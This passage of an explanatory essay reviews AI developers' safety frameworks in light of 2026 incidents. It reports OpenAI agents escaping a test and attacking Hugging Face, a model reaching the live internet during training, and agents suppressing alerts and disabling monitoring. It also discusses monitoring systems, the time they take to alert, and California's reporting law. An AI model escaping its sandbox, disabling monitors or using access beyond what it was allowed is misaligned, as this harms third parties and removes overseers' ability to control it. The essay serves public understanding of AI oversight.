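OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a less dramatic case. The company gave some staff limited access to a model built for long tasks, and the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. The model's persistence had given it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted, a problem closest to the research category of long-range autonomy. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. Gradual internal use had allowed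 the company to find the problem before the model reached the public.

In September, another OpenAI model reached the live internet from a training run. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, describes what appears to be the same incident, in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task.

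| Incident | Stage | Place on the company's list | Could a release check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Internal evaluation | Cyberattacks in the top tier, autonomy in the research tier | No, because it happened during testing |
| Break-ins at three organisations (Anthropic) | Cybersecurity tests | Sabotage listed; no separate threshold for cyberattacks in February | No, for the same reason |
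| New failures in a long-running model (OpenAI) | Limited internal use | Closest to autonomy, in the research tier | Existing tests missed them |
| Access to the live internet (OpenAI) | Training | Same combination as the Hugging Face attack | Not before it happened; monitoring caught it |

These four incidents are evidence about outcomes, but they are too few to show whether short lists work better than long ones. As with the EU code, the main weakness seems to have been that the companies applied their lists at the wrong stage. Adding mental health or discrimination to a company's required tests would not have better protected it against any of the four. An open search for what could go wrong during the tests themselves might have helped.

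The procedures in California's law come closer to covering these events than many company thresholds do. They include how a developer manages risks from its internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. The attack on Hugging Face also matches two types of hazard in the law, an unsupervised cyberattack and a loss of control, but it does not appear to have reached the required size, since nobody has reported 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

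The law's duty to report serious incidents may not have covered it either. If no one was hurt and no catastrophe followed, a developer must report only if the model used deception to defeat its controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that materially raised the catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether an escape from a cybersecurity test meets those conditions. A regulator who wants to learn from near misses would need a broader reporting duty.

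### The danger of hindsight

It is fairer to judge OpenAI's framework by what it required staff to do before the accident than by whether one of its lines seems to match the accident in hindsight. The framework had eight categories in two tiers, and each covered many possible events, so such a line is easy to find afterward. The line about isolation stands out now because of what happened in July.

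California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given that the company chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The line in the framework supports part of this claim, because it shows that OpenAI knew agents might one day get past its barriers. It does not show that anyone knew these barriers would fail in this test.

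CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports a stronger allegation, that before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. If Bonta can prove it, the objection about hindsight is much weaker, because the warnings came before the harm. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told CBS in August that the attack had felt "very weird and unprecedented".

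Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. That count doesn't show how serious each incident was, and calculating a rate would also require the number of tests and training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions a wave of further admissions after the attack, including the hacking of an Australian government website. Companies looked harder for such events after July, so a rising count could reflect better detection as well as more escapes.

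Bonta's lawsuit also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI had listed this hazard too, under undermining safeguards in the research tier. Hazards from that tier have now turned up several times, which is a reason to think OpenAI ranked them too low. They may also be easier to notice than a successful attempt to build a weapon, which might stay hidden until someone used the weapon.

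To measure what better monitoring would have achieved, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its new system. The system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is an encouraging sign that there would be time to intervene, but OpenAI designed the system after studying the attack, and a fair test requires an event its designers have not seen. The system passed such a test in the September incident, though one case cannot establish how often it would miss an escape or raise a false alarm.

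### How the companies changed their rules

The biggest changes concern the stage that the release checks had not covered. After the attack, OpenAI stopped work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then examined each type of work separately before allowing it to resume. For two weeks, it also paused one kind of training on models intended for release. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training its most advanced models without live internet access and reviewing a model's safety before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release.

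Monitoring now covers all tests and reinforcement learning runs (training by reward) that involve tools and use a sufficiently capable model. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Developers rarely publish figures for the computing power needed to check everything instead of a few selected activities. OpenAI presumably has enough, but a smaller developer might have to choose which runs to monitor, and could make the same mistake in ranking them.

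OpenAI has changed its Preparedness Framework more slowly than its practice. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical threshold. It first rated a model Critical for cyberattacks in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, apparently without having published the update. OpenAI had announced tougher requirements in separate posts, so the model still had protections, but someone who read only the framework would not know what Critical now requires.

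OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a developer should document why its most advanced reinforcement learning runs are safe before continuing them. The eventual goal is a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration because models can develop abilities that nobody predicted. A safety case could cover hazards outside the tracked list, since its author has to defend the claim that the whole run is safe, not just that three capabilities are below a threshold. As with the Canadian and American environmental reports, its quality would depend on whether somebody challenges the argument.

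OpenAI has begun to let outsiders do so. It agreed to host assessors from four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, inside the company. Transluce will look for what is missing from OpenAI's tests of alignment, meaning how well a model follows its developers' intentions. But critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the assessors have narrow access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read staff's internal messages about their work. She argued that employees help an assessor find blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

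Anthropic has said it will set up a similar programme. It also delayed early-stage training of new advanced models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any safety incidents. The delay therefore cannot count as a response to the break-ins, though it may have given staff more time to improve their safeguards.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since suggested a limit based on a model's general capability instead of a list of hazards. InfoCom reports that companies would have to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed an agreed level. The main measure would be perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. The first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

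Such a limit could trigger extra care for a danger that nobody has named, which no hazard list can do reliably. But the measure has serious weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Even with a reliable limit, a company would know only when to look harder, and its staff would still have to decide which hazards to examine.
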